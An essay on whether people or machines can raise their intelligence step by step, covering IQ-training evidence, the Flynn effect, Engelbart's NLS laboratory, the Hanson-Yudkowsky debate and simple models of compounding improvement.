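*Training Working Memory for Two Years* (Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm, 2022) found no evidence of transfer to intelligence, which counts against the objection that a few weeks of training is too little. Working-memory training shows how a bad test could mislead a group trying to raise intelligence step by step. If the group judged its progress by n-back scores, it would see a large improvement, keep the exercise, and start the next round with the same reasoning ability as before.

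### The Flynn effect

Over the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade in developed countries. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The rise is easy to miss because publishers regularly reset the average to 100. Researchers detect it by giving the same people an old and a new version of a test and finding that they score lower on the new one, or by giving the same version to successive generations. At this rate, a person with an average score at the start of a century would score about 70 by the standards used at the end of it, which is around the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Few people believe that most of their great-grandparents were intellectually disabled, so it is unclear what the tests measured.

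The dispute is about g, or general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is a statistical summary of this tendency. Some parts of an IQ test reflect g more strongly than others. If g had risen, one would expect scores to rise most on those parts.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analysed data from 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive versions of an IQ test between 1957 and 1999. General ability (g), estimated from all the parts of the test together, rose by 3.1 points per decade. But the gains on eight of the 11 parts were larger or smaller than expected from how closely each part is linked to g. Scores on tasks such as putting pictures in order rose more than expected, and vocabulary scores rose less.

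Some psychologists call such gains "hollow" because people seem to have got better at certain puzzles without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues disagree, arguing that g is only a statistic and shouldn't be confused with intelligence, and that uneven changes can still matter. Iodine deficiency and brain injuries also damage some abilities more than others, and nobody calls that damage hollow. Giangrande and colleagues suggest that richer and more modern societies reward people for specialising, so abilities rise at different rates.

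Austrian results fit this idea. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) reports that scores there rose between 2005 and 2018 while different abilities became less strongly correlated. Giangrande and colleagues caution, however, that weaker correlations do not show whether the average level of g rose or fell.

The rise may also be ending. Researchers have reported stagnation in Australia, falling scores in Norway, and either a slowdown or a fall in the United States, depending on the study. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) found a reversal in the reasoning scores of German secondary-school students. Other researchers accept that the gains have slowed but suspect that the reversals come from flaws in the studies.

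The Flynn effect is encouraging for premise 1, because it is much too fast for genetic change to explain and so must be due in large part to people's surroundings. The usual proposed causes are better nutrition, medicine and schooling. It is less encouraging for premise 3, because even with hundreds of samples and a rise of perhaps 30 points, psychologists still disagree about whether people became more intelligent. If a small group gains three points from a new method, an IQ test will not settle whether its members became more intelligent.

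### A year of school

Schooling is the best-supported way to raise IQ scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 42 data sets. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that these covered more than 600,000 people. The estimated gain from a year of education ranged from about one to five points, depending on how researchers measured it.

Researchers can't randomly assign children to different amounts of schooling, but school rules sometimes create similar comparisons. Children born just before a school's cut-off date start a year earlier than children born just after it, though they are almost the same age. Studies comparing these groups find a gain of 5.23 IQ points from the extra year. Other studies compare pupils who had to stay on after the school-leaving age rose with those who could still leave, and find an average gain of 2.06 points per extra year. Norway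 extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, in different districts at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 Norwegian men, whose scores on entering military service at 19 were about 3.7 points higher for each extra year of schooling.

The third method is weaker. Researchers compare adults who had the same childhood score but different amounts of higher education, and find a gain of 1.20 points per year of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) argues that this is an overestimate, because childhood scores are imprecise. If two children both score 110 and only one goes to university, that child was probably a little brighter than the score showed. This weakness matters for bootstrapping because the people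 who would run the loop are adults, most of whom have already finished school.

Psychologists also disagree about whether school raises general ability or a set of specific skills. IQ tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, so schools may raise scores partly by teaching what the tests cover. But *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022), a study of 6,567 children aged nine to 11, found that schooling also improved working memory and fluid intelligence.

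School therefore seems to do at least some of what brain training was meant to do. One difference is that a year of school takes around a thousand hours, while the longest course in Jaeggi's first experiment took about eight. In *Working memory training won't make you more intelligent*, Young describes education as broad training for several hours a day over many years. The breadth may matter more than the hours, since two years of memory training did not help. Either way, the loop is slow, because each round takes a year and the effect is so small that researchers need hundreds of people to detect it.

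### Judging someone cleverer than the judge

Instead of relying on IQ tests, a group could track whether people get better at finding the next improvement. This measures the ability that bootstrapping needs, but each round gives only one result, and one quick discovery might be luck.

Every test also has an upper limit on the ability it can measure. Only about one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160, so a publisher who tries out a new test on 2,000 people will probably have nobody at that level to calibrate it with. And if people become much cleverer than the people who write the tests, the test writers may be unable to come up with questions that are hard enough, or to recognise a correct answer they had not thought of.

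Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes most people a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 works. A mathematician can follow each step of a proof they could never have invented, and if the proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every line. An amateur who doesn't understand a grandmaster's moves can still see who won. Engelbart wanted to start with programmers partly because a program faces the rigorous test of "Does it actually work?" For tasks like these, a judge can recognise minds stronger than their own, and even rank them.

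These checks cover only part of what makes someone good at the work. A person may give a valid proof of a theorem that nobody needs, or write a program that exactly meets a mistaken specification. A cleverer programmer might have pointed out the mistake and built something else.

Research taste, the ability to pick problems worth working on, is especially hard to judge. Suppose one scientist's projects succeed 30 per cent of the time and another's 20 per cent. Over a career, this difference might separate a famous laboratory from an ordinary one. But by the same rule as before, a judge would need to see about 300 projects from each scientist to detect it reliably, and few scientists start that many. The judge would also have to decide what counts as a success, which itself takes taste.

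Wisdom is even harder to judge. Someone who follows a friend's advice and turns down a job never finds out how the job would have gone. Good advice can also look foolish to a person who doesn't understand the reasons for it, so judges who trust their own opinion will mark down a wiser person on the very questions that person understands better than they do. Judges who defer instead can't tell a wise person from a confident fraud. Asking for an explanation helps, but a cleverer person may also be better at making a bad argument sound convincing. Judges can also record people's predictions and check which come true, though this works best for questions that events will settle soon.

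Supporters of bootstrapping have a good reply, which is that the judges in each round only have to assess people slightly more capable than themselves. If the change works, the judges can adopt it too before the next round, which keeps the gap between judge and candidate small however far the group has come.

Raising intelligence step by step works only if judgement improves along with everything else. Speed and output are easier to see than judgement, so a group is more likely to keep a change that makes people fast and confident than one that makes them careful. If the change also makes them slightly more careless, they will assess the next change less well than they assessed the last. The group can protect itself to some extent by testing people on old problems with known answers, and by asking people who have not adopted the change to check the work. These precautions would expose a loss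 of skill at proofs or programming fairly quickly, but a loss of taste might go unnoticed for years.

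## Engelbart's programme: researchers who build their own tools

In 1963 Engelbart got the money to try the loop on himself and his colleagues. Licklider, who by then ran the computing office of ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for a project at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, California. The researchers would build computer tools for thinking and use them every day, including to build the next ones. The plan was Engelbart's 1962 report, which gave a loose theory of where intelligence comes from and then instructions for a small group of programmers.

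### Intelligence as organisation

Engelbart called the thing he wanted to improve the H-LAM/T system, short for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Artifacts are physical objects, such as pencils and computers, that help people handle things or symbols. Language includes the concepts people divide the world into as well as the words for them. Methodology means the procedures people follow to reach a goal, and training lets them use the other three. A person who grew up without cars may have the same senses, muscles and brain as a taxi driver, but cannot drive through city traffic. They can learn to if somebody breaks the skill into small steps that each build on the last.

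Engelbart thought people handle every complex problem like this, because nobody can grasp one all at once. To write a memo, a manager plans it, works out what to say, composes the text, types it and sends it round. Each of these tasks consists of smaller ones, down to single movements of the fingers, and the manager uses many of the same small tasks in other work. Improving one small task can therefore change how people do the larger tasks that contain it. These changes can then create a use for small skills that were worth little before.

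Engelbart imagined taking a computer apart to find out where the intelligence in such a system comes from. A programmer could show that a clever process consists of simpler functions, which consist of basic machine commands. A machine designer could show how storage units and adders carry out the commands, a logic designer how simple switching circuits make up an adder, and a circuit engineer could point to the transistors. None of them would find the thinking device that a layman might imagine inside the computer, only simpler parts that somebody has organised well. Engelbart concluded that intelligence depends mostly on organisation, and that human intelligence must likewise come from the way nerve cells work together.

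This changed his mind about the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which people had jokingly suggested during the study. He had at first rejected it because he thought the only hope was to match existing human intelligence better to the problems. But if intelligence comes from organisation, people can increase it without changing their native ability, by organising what the brain already does into further levels. By this reasoning, he wrote, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

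The argument explains why better tools can count as more intelligence, but not how much intelligence they can add. Engelbart noted that the person and the artifacts are the only physical parts of the system, so its ultimate capability depends on what they can do. The comparison with a computer is also incomplete, because engineers can describe every level of a computer but nobody can do this for a brain. Engelbart could accept this gap because he meant to add new levels only at the top, where people can see what they are doing.

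Engelbart tied a brick to a pencil to test a related idea. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits how its members see the world. Engelbart added that a culture's language and thinking both depend on how people handle symbols outside their heads. To show how much symbols help inside the head, he had used the example of a shepherd with 27 sheep, who only has to remember one number but without numbers would have to remember what each sheep looked like. To test the effect of external tools, he would ideally have given people something much better than a pencil, but it was simpler to give them something worse.

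The brick did make writing worse, but the experiment involved only a few lines of handwriting, and Engelbart offered its lesson about whole civilisations only as intuitive support. A bad tool can also hurt more than a good one helps. A brick would slow down someone who already writes as fast as they can think of things to say, but a faster pencil would help them little.

### The research plan

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), Engelbart expected some of these tools, such as machines for rearranging text, to come onto the market slowly without any plan, while people changed their habits a little at a time. He thought a deliberate research effort could go considerably faster because it could explore changes to tools and working methods together.

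The 1962 report recommends starting with computer programmers. They can work on realistic problems alone and without a reference library, which makes experiments easier. Programs have an exact grammar, so a computer can help with them in ways it couldn't help with a diplomat's letters. Programmers already use computers and formal methods, so new tools would seem less strange to them than to other professionals. Their skill is also relatively easy to measure.

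Engelbart's most important reason was that the research itself needed a great deal of programming. His researchers would be making tools for people with complex intellectual problems, and they had such problems themselves. Any tool that helped programmers would therefore help to make the next tool. He called this feedback "regenerative", a word engineers use for circuits that feed part of their output back into the input to strengthen a signal.

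In the first stage, which he called Activity A1, four to six people would try to get better at programming, specifically "the kind that you find you have to do in your research." They would begin with simple ways of writing and rearranging text on a screen and work up to larger skills. For instance, they might leave labels in their programs that had no effect when a program ran but helped the computer answer questions about it later.

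Engelbart wanted this first set of tools to be "a quick and rough scaffolding" instead of a careful structure. He thought even rough tools could help with the harder work ahead. Using them would also help the researchers understand the problem better, and they might then discard ideas that they would otherwise have spent months perfecting. He wanted a few people to monitor the whole effort and judge its progress.

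If A1 succeeded, Engelbart would split the work. Activity A2 would have the best equipment and would make tools for the researchers themselves. He described it as "lifting itself by the bootstraps". Activity A3 would turn the results into practical systems for people outside, beginning with other programmers. The first general system would include kits for solving problems and for making tools, so that its owners could extend it to suit their own work. Activity A4 would get people to apply the new methods to society's most critical problems, which he suspected might by then be the hardest part. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes his early aim as a set of pilot "outposts", where highly capable people would experiment with future ways of working.

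The report illustrates the gains Engelbart hoped for with a fictional demonstration by a researcher called Joe. In it, three people working together with Joe's system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it, and sociologists, biologists and lawyers become proficient after 15 hours of training. These numbers are fictional, and nobody had measured anything like them.

An obvious weakness of the plan is that people who build tools for themselves learn mainly what suits people like them. Engelbart expected A3 to study its outside users, and by 1968 his group recognised that working on its own tools gave it a limited view of how other people would experience them.

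### NLS and the 1968 demonstration

The laboratory, eventually known as the Augmentation Research Center, built a computer system called NLS ("oN-Line System"). Its members used NLS to write and edit documents, run programs and schedule their work. While looking for better ways to communicate with the computer, they developed the mouse. They paired it with a keyset, a small device with five keys pressed in combinations, which let a practised user give many commands without reaching for the ordinary keyboard.

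On 9 December 1968 Engelbart and his colleagues demonstrated the system at a computing conference in San Francisco. Most people then used computers by handing in a job and waiting for the result. For 90 minutes the group edited text live on a screen, followed links between documents and talked by video with colleagues at the laboratory. Charles Irby, who later worked for Engelbart, recalls in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby* that he arrived with no idea what to expect and was "completely blown away".

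This way of working led directly to the next tools. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, describe the Journal, a feature the group began building in 1969. Members could submit memos or half-formed ideas, and NLS stored each entry permanently under its own number so that anybody could find and link to it. The Journal took in more than 30,000 entries in about five years. The group also used it to send messages to one another, some years before most office workers had email.

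The first half of the plan worked. A small group built tools, used them all day and built more tools with them. It is much harder to tell how much each tool sped up the next. Engelbart had expected the gains to be too obvious to need careful measurement, and the laboratory was changing in other ways. It had about 30 people by 1969 and, according to the Computer History Museum, 50 at its peak. Over the same period it moved from a computer that served one person at a time to one that served several. With more staff and better machines, the group would have made faster progress even if its earlier tools had been useless for building new ones.

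The quality of the staff is another possible cause. Donald Wallace, a member of the laboratory, later told Bardini that many of its inventions had the personality of whoever built them, and that Engelbart had gathered the best people in the industry "almost by accident". If Wallace was right, much of the success came from the staff. The two causes are hard to separate, because exciting tools also help attract talented people.

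### How the laboratory came apart

Engelbart next looked for users outside his laboratory. In 1967 ARPA was planning the ARPANET, a network of research computers that later grew into the internet, and he volunteered to run its information centre, hoping that the scientists who used the network would become the next users of NLS. His own staff did not welcome the news. When he asked other laboratories what they wanted from the centre, they gave vague or contradictory answers, though most expected a library. The service went online in late 1971 and had to satisfy these laboratories while also advancing Engelbart's research.

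Meanwhile, some of Engelbart's most experienced engineers, including Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, known as PARC. ARPA stopped funding the laboratory in 1974. In 1977 the Stanford Research Institute sold NLS to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, and about 20 members of the group, including Engelbart, went with it. Tymshare renamed the system Augment and had little interest in further research. The aerospace company McDonnell Douglas later bought Tymshare, and Engelbart retired in 1986.

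Historians and former members have suggested several explanations for the collapse, including bad management. In January 1972 Engelbart divided the staff into four discussion groups called PODs, with compulsory meetings of at least two hours a week, to develop both the organisation and the people in it. The minutes, which Bardini and Friedewald found in the Journal, show that the groups talked about raising children, philosophies of life and the drug trade. They also talked about Engelbart, and one person complained that he "goes off in a corner and hatches ideas". After three months some groups considered the experiment a success and others wanted to end it. The committee's chairman wrote, "Frankly we don't know what the hell is going on." A consultant concluded that relations with the leader dominated the laboratory more than they do most workplaces.

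The PODs were meant to be part of the bootstrapping because they changed how the group worked. But nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as success, so the staff could not decide whether to keep them. Members could tell at once whether a new editing command was useful, but they argued for months about a new way of running meetings.

Some of the staff then turned to Erhard Seminars Training, a self-improvement course known for harsh and humiliating methods, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Much of the evidence for what happened next comes from a thinly disguised fictional account by Jacques Vallée, who had seen it from the inside. Bernstein (2024), reviewing Bardini's book about the laboratory, found this reliance on fiction uncomfortable but noted that the group's electronic records support Vallée's account. Vallée stood by the story in a later interview. Staff had begun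 leaving for PARC before the first POD met, so the experiments of 1972 cannot have caused the problem, though they may have made it worse.

A better-documented explanation is that the group was too focused on its own system. Richard Watson, one of its managers, wrote in January 1972 that people at a network meeting regarded the laboratory and its information centre as "somewhat of a joke". In October 1973 he suggested that bootstrapping was partly to blame. The information centre had to use NLS, he wrote, and "often has had to perceive" network users' needs "in NLS terms". Its staff sometimes missed what those users wanted because they were looking for things that NLS could do. Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the centre, complained that her colleagues treated it as a "foster child".

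The mail system illustrates the problem. NLS mail was more sophisticated than its rivals and worked closely with the Journal, but it suited people logged in to the same computer. Other network users chose simpler programs, and NLS mail never spread beyond the laboratory. Watson also pointed out that researchers want to keep changing a system, while the people who depend on it want it to stay the same. Rough, temporary solutions that made sense for six programmers were a nuisance to outsiders, and even the staff complained in 1972 about "hurried, short-term, make-shift efforts" that nobody went back to fix.

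The Doug Engelbart Institute describes this stage more favourably. It says that outside users worked closely with the developers to refine the system, and that the innovators at every stage were "their own best users". Both accounts could be true, but of different users. But Watson's memo is better evidence than a later summary by an institute that promotes Engelbart's ideas, because he was describing his own laboratory's failures as they happened.

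Long training probably mattered too, though there is less evidence for it. Newcomers had to learn the 31 combinations of the keyset's five keys before they could work at full speed. The builders had already learned them and benefited every day, so they were poor judges of how much the training would put off everyone else. At PARC, designers who cared more about ease of use kept the mouse and paired it with an ordinary keyboard, a combination Engelbart thought made no sense.

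Cheaper personal computers help to explain why Augment faded away after the sale to Tymshare in 1977. It was designed for people who shared a large computer, and by the 1980s an office could buy small machines of its own. Personal computers arrived too late to explain the loss of ARPA's funding, which ended in 1974, three years before the first popular ready-made models went on sale.

The evidence suggests that the laboratory ran out of sponsors willing to pay for improvements while it still had more to make. The sponsors wanted a dependable service, and getting better at building NLS did not make the group better at providing one. This counts against a simple reading of premise 4, since an improvement can speed up the next round of invention without helping with the other work that keeps a laboratory open. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have since argued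 over why Engelbart's gains did not compound.

Engelbart's ideas outlasted his laboratory. PARC, Apple and Microsoft turned the mouse, windows and linked documents into ordinary products, and Engelbart received the National Medal of Technology in 2000. The history suggests that builders should not be the only users of their tools. It doesn't show that they should avoid using them, since PARC's researchers also used the machines they built. Programmers who use AI coding tools to improve those tools are in much the same position as Engelbart's first group.

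### Getting better at getting better

Engelbart later divided an organisation's work into three levels. A-level work is the organisation's ordinary job, B-level work improves how it does that job, and C-level work improves the B-level work. In *Getting Ideas into Action*, Bryk, Gomez and Grunow (2010) apply the scheme to American community colleges. Teaching a mathematics class is A-level work. A college office does B-level work when it studies pass rates so that teachers can raise them. C-level work takes place between colleges, when several try solutions to a similar problem and compare the results.

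A single college that tries a new course can't easily tell whether the results come from the course or from local conditions. If 20 colleges try it, they can see where it works, and they may learn how to run such trials better. Engelbart called a group of organisations that does this a networked improvement community, and described its aim as "getting better at getting better". Bryk and colleagues saw similar arrangements in the volunteers who wrote the Linux operating system and in the semiconductor companies that planned their research together while they competed.

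They also helped start a network of their own. At the time, 60 to 70 per cent of students whom community colleges sent to remedial mathematics never completed the required courses. Nineteen colleges each supplied three teachers, a researcher and a senior administrator, and together they developed Statway, a one-year statistics course that also taught the remedial mathematics.

Feygin, Nolan and colleagues (2020) report in *Evidence for Networked Improvement Communities* that in the programme's third and fourth years, Statway students were five times more likely to earn college-level mathematics credit than similar students in ordinary remedial classes. But the Statway students also took a different course, with different teaching methods and specially trained teachers. A single college might have achieved the same result by designing a good course without joining a network, so Feygin and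 colleagues declined to credit the gain to the network itself.

Their review began with 318 articles, of which seven qualified. Only four of the seven measured results for students. Three of those four concerned Statway or a sister course. The fourth found rising test scores in some rural New Zealand schools but had no comparison group. In another of the seven, staff at high schools in Florida and Texas believed in repeated cycles of testing and revision but found them laborious and discouraging. Some worried that administrators would use the data to judge them.

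In a later and much larger test, the Gates Foundation spent more than $300 million between 2018 and 2025 on 34 networks, each with about 20 secondary schools. Musaddiq, Seifert and Schlosser (2026) compared the networks' students with similar students in other schools in *Evaluation of the Networks for School Improvement (NSI) Initiative*. Networks that focused on 13- and 14-year-olds raised mathematics scores enough to move a student from the 37th percentile to the 40th, but did not improve English scores or attendance. Those that focused on the next year group raised average grades by about 0.11 on a four-point scale and the share of courses passed by three or four percentage points. Networks meant to prepare students for college had no effect on graduation or college enrolment. Others raised the share of students who completed the financial aid form by three to five percentage points,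 but not the share who went to college.

The gain in mathematics is about 0.08 standard deviations. By the 16/d² rule, researchers would need roughly 2,500 students per group to detect it reliably, and more if students at the same school resemble one another. A school with a few hundred students could not have confirmed such a gain on its own, which is a good argument for networks. RAND's *Evaluation of Networks for School Improvement* (2026) describes the successful effects as similar in size to those of common alternatives such as teacher training.

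These results show that organised B-level and C-level work can modestly improve A-level outcomes. Engelbart made the stronger claim that a community that gets better at getting better should find improvements faster over time. RAND found that the effects varied from year to year. Schools with clear gains tended to have stable teams, supportive leaders and connections to other schools, but a well-run school might have all of these and would probably improve anyway. Many teams also left their improvement cycles unfinished: they planned and made a change but never studied the result or decided what to do next.

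## Whether the gains compound or die out

In Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns, each gain in intelligence is half as large as the one before. The return factor, k, is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible in the next round, so in this illustration k is 0.5. If k stays the same, a first gain of g leads to a gain of kg, then k²g, and so on. Everything after the first gain is k times the whole series, so the total T equals g + kT, which gives T = g/(1−k). With k at 0.1, a first gain of 20 per cent grows to only about 22 per cent, and with k at 0.5 it grows to 40 per cent. At k = 1 every round adds another 20 points for as long as people keep going, and above 1 each round adds more than the one before. (The formula adds the gains together. If each gain multiplies the ability already there, the total is slightly higher, which is why Chalmers's series,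 with its first gain of 10 per cent, ends at about 21 per cent instead of 20.)

When k is close to 1, small differences in it greatly change the total gain. A first gain of 20 per cent eventually adds up to 200 per cent if k is 0.9, 400 per cent if it is 0.95, and 2,000 per cent if it is 0.99. A group would have to measure k very precisely to predict its total gain, but a test on a handful of programmers can miss even a fairly large gain in a single round. k can also change, falling if people find the easiest improvements first and rising again if a discovery opens up a new field.

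Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed k from nuclear physics in late 2008, while arguing with Robin Hanson about Engelbart and AI in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of such a pile. Each time they moved it, the neutron count climbed and then levelled off, because k was still below 1. Then they pulled the rod out another 12 inches and k reached 1.0006. The count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down, whereas with k at 0.9994 it would have levelled off again.

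Yudkowsky called the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction inexact. One neutron is much like another, but nobody can make the same improvement to a piece of software twice, so each round needs a new idea. Fermi could calculate when his pile's neutron multiplication factor would pass 1, but nobody can make the equivalent calculation for a research group.

### The UberTool debate

Tools sometimes form a loop in which tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. The argument began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which would pick a promising loop, spend millions on it, and keep the best results to itself until it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He thought such loops contribute to ordinary economic growth, but that bursts of unusually quick improvement soon run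 out. By his count, no more than three bursts in all of history had made a large and lasting difference to world economic growth.

The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it. He acknowledged that Engelbart never expected to take over the world, but asked how far an observer in the 1960s should have expected Engelbart's team to get.

In *Friendly Teams* (15 November 2008), Hanson wrote that Engelbart's tools did not seem to have made his team "radically productive", even at improving their tools. Hanson doubted that travelling through time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. The laboratory's mail system, which suited its builders but never caught on with anyone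 else, fits this explanation.

On 26 November Yudkowsky replied with a different explanation, that Engelbart had underestimated how much thinking happens unnoticed. Writers notice when they have to retype a page, but they can't observe how their brains come up with a good argument. If retyping is only a tenth as large a share of the effort of writing as Engelbart supposed, a machine he expected to make writers 20 per cent better would make them only 2 per cent better. Being able to revise more easily also doesn't necessarily make a writer better at inventing writing machines.

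Hanson had already objected to a similar estimate, asking whether Yudkowsky really thought modern computers made office workers only 10 per cent more productive, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that even a 50 per cent gain would not matter much if people got it only once. He compared it to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose the compiler is run on itself and becomes 20 per cent faster. It then has time to find a few more shortcuts, so a second pass brings the total gain to 24 per cent and a third to 24.8. The total never passes 25 per cent, because k, the ratio of each added gain to the one before, is only 0.2.

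Yudkowsky also argued that a small group depends mostly on other people's progress. If a laboratory makes 1 per cent of the progress it depends on and becomes 50 per cent more productive, the total rises from 1 to 0.99 + 0.01 × 1.5, or 1.005, so the laboratory advances half a per cent faster. Hanson made a related point the next day, in extracts from an essay he wrote in 1999. He thought futurists tend to imagine self-sufficient small groups, although modern wealth depends on a worldwide division of labour. The two men therefore largely agreed about why Engelbart could not have pulled far ahead of the world, but they disagreed about whether an AI could.

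This second argument is weaker against bootstrapping in general. It explains why no single laboratory pulls far ahead of the others, but humanity as a whole makes all the progress it uses, so the 1 per cent becomes 100 per cent if everybody shares the tools. Yudkowsky remarked that the mouse did spread across the world, but as part of "a broad slow cascade" that merged into ordinary economic growth. Engelbart wanted other people to have his tools, so he had no reason to consider this a failure.

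The argument about hidden thinking is more worrying, because it applies to everyone who uses the tools. But the figures of 20 per cent and 2 per cent are only illustrations. Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring much more than a single paper by Engelbart stated, and nobody had measured how much the laboratory's software made its members better inventors.

If hidden thinking is the obstacle, changing the brain might get past it. Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine that Engelbart's IQ had risen by one point with every click of his mouse. Hanson was sceptical of any such leap. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. Nobody fully understands why New York works so well, and Hanson thought a city works mainly because people have got many details right. He did not expect a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly produce a far better one, and he expected minds to improve gradually for the same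 reason. This view suits bootstrappers in that it makes piecemeal improvement the normal way to improve a mind, but it also implies that they should not expect quick improvement.

### How much of the work a tool can reach

The argument about hidden thinking can be written as a formula. Suppose a tool helps with a share f of the work and makes that part s times faster. A job that used to take one day now takes (1−f) + f/s days, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1−f) + f/s). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even if the tool is infinitely fast, the rest of the work takes as long as before, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1−f).

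| Share of the work helped (f) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.74 | 4.26 | 6.67 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

If a writer spends a tenth of their time struggling with the typewriter, eliminating that struggle would make them only about 11 per cent faster. Further improvements to the machine can't exceed that limit unless they also speed up the rest of the writer's work.

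The 0.85 in the table comes from a record Licklider kept of his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his thinking time getting into a position to think, mainly by searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their results and then saw what he needed to know within seconds. If a computer could have done all his preparation instantly, he would have worked almost seven times as fast.

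One man's record of a few months is poor evidence for a number like that. Licklider knew that his sample was inadequate, though he feared he was typical, and he found that keeping records was the main thing he did. He also had to decide for himself what counted as preparation, and the limit depends heavily on that decision. It falls to 4 if the true share was 75 per cent and rises to 20 if it was 95 per cent. He recorded only the hours he regarded as work, so he would have missed the hard creative labour that Yudkowsky thought might happen in the shower. Still, the study makes it believable that one technical worker in 1957 spent most of the day on clerical tasks, so 10 per cent is not a safe guess for everybody.

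Even with Licklider's figure, the gains soon shrink. Suppose his tools for preparation become ten times faster in each of three rounds. The first round makes him 4.3 times as productive, the second multiplies his productivity by only about 1.5, and the third adds 5 per cent. The gains shrink because the tools don't help with thinking, which took up 15 per cent of his time at the start and takes up 64 per cent after the first round. To keep making large gains, he would need tools that help with thinking. AI assistants matter to this argument because they may help with some of it.

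The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it holds the mix of tasks fixed. Licklider found that what he chose to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on how much clerical work it would take. With faster tools he might have taken on problems he had been avoiding, and the formula leaves out the value of solving them. Engelbart hoped his writing machine would have the same effect.

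### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Some AI researchers came to doubt that any machine could keep improving itself. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes a saying in the field that the idea is a "bootstrap fallacy". The saying came from decades of attempts to build programs that learned to learn better, all of which stalled at a disappointingly low level.

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, is one of the best-known cases. It had rules of thumb for designing things, such as fleets for a war game called Traveller, and further rules for improving its rules. It became champion at the game without having played a human before. Yudkowsky considered its loop more closed than any before it, because Eurisko could change even the rules it used to change its rules. Yet its improvements led to too few new ones, and its progress died out even though Lenat pruned its rules. So a system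 that can modify every part of itself can still have a k below 1.

Hall gives arguments on both sides. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee, and humans may have a similar limit. Fast learners also need strong built-in assumptions about what they are likely to find, and these assumptions limit what they can learn. On the other side, evolution searches blindly, as Eurisko partly did, and one might have expected it to stall at single-celled life, but it went on to produce animals and people.

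Hall found the example of science most persuasive. A scientist has a limited memory, grows old and dies, but the scientific community keeps what its members discover and replaces its basic theories when they fail. Hall saw no upper bound on what the community could learn, and reasoned that anyone who could build a machine as clever as a person could also build a community of such machines.

The general claim that systems cannot improve themselves looks less convincing after AlphaGo Zero, although that program improved only at Go. Science is a more relevant example for people, and it supports the kind of loop Engelbart wanted, in which a group keeps improving even though each member has limits. But the lack of an upper bound does not establish premise 5, because scientists could keep making discoveries forever while each one took longer than the last.

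### Three kinds of growth

Speeds are easier to compare if we treat improvement as continuous. Suppose the ability to find improvements, I, grows at a rate of c·I^p, where c sets the overall pace and p describes how much current ability helps. If p is 0, ability doesn't help, and I grows by the same amount every year. If p is 1, doubling I doubles the rate of improvement, so I grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest. If p is greater than 1, doubling I more than doubles the rate.

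This table shows what happens when I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year.

| p | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | twice as long as the last |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | the same time |
| 2 | infinite | – | – | half as long |

With p at 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after about nine years and eleven months. In reality something would run out first, such as energy. With p below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but there is no ceiling. With a constant k below 1, by contrast, the total can never pass g/(1−k). "Diminishing returns" can therefore mean that progress slows or that it practically ends, and people who use the phrase don't always say which.

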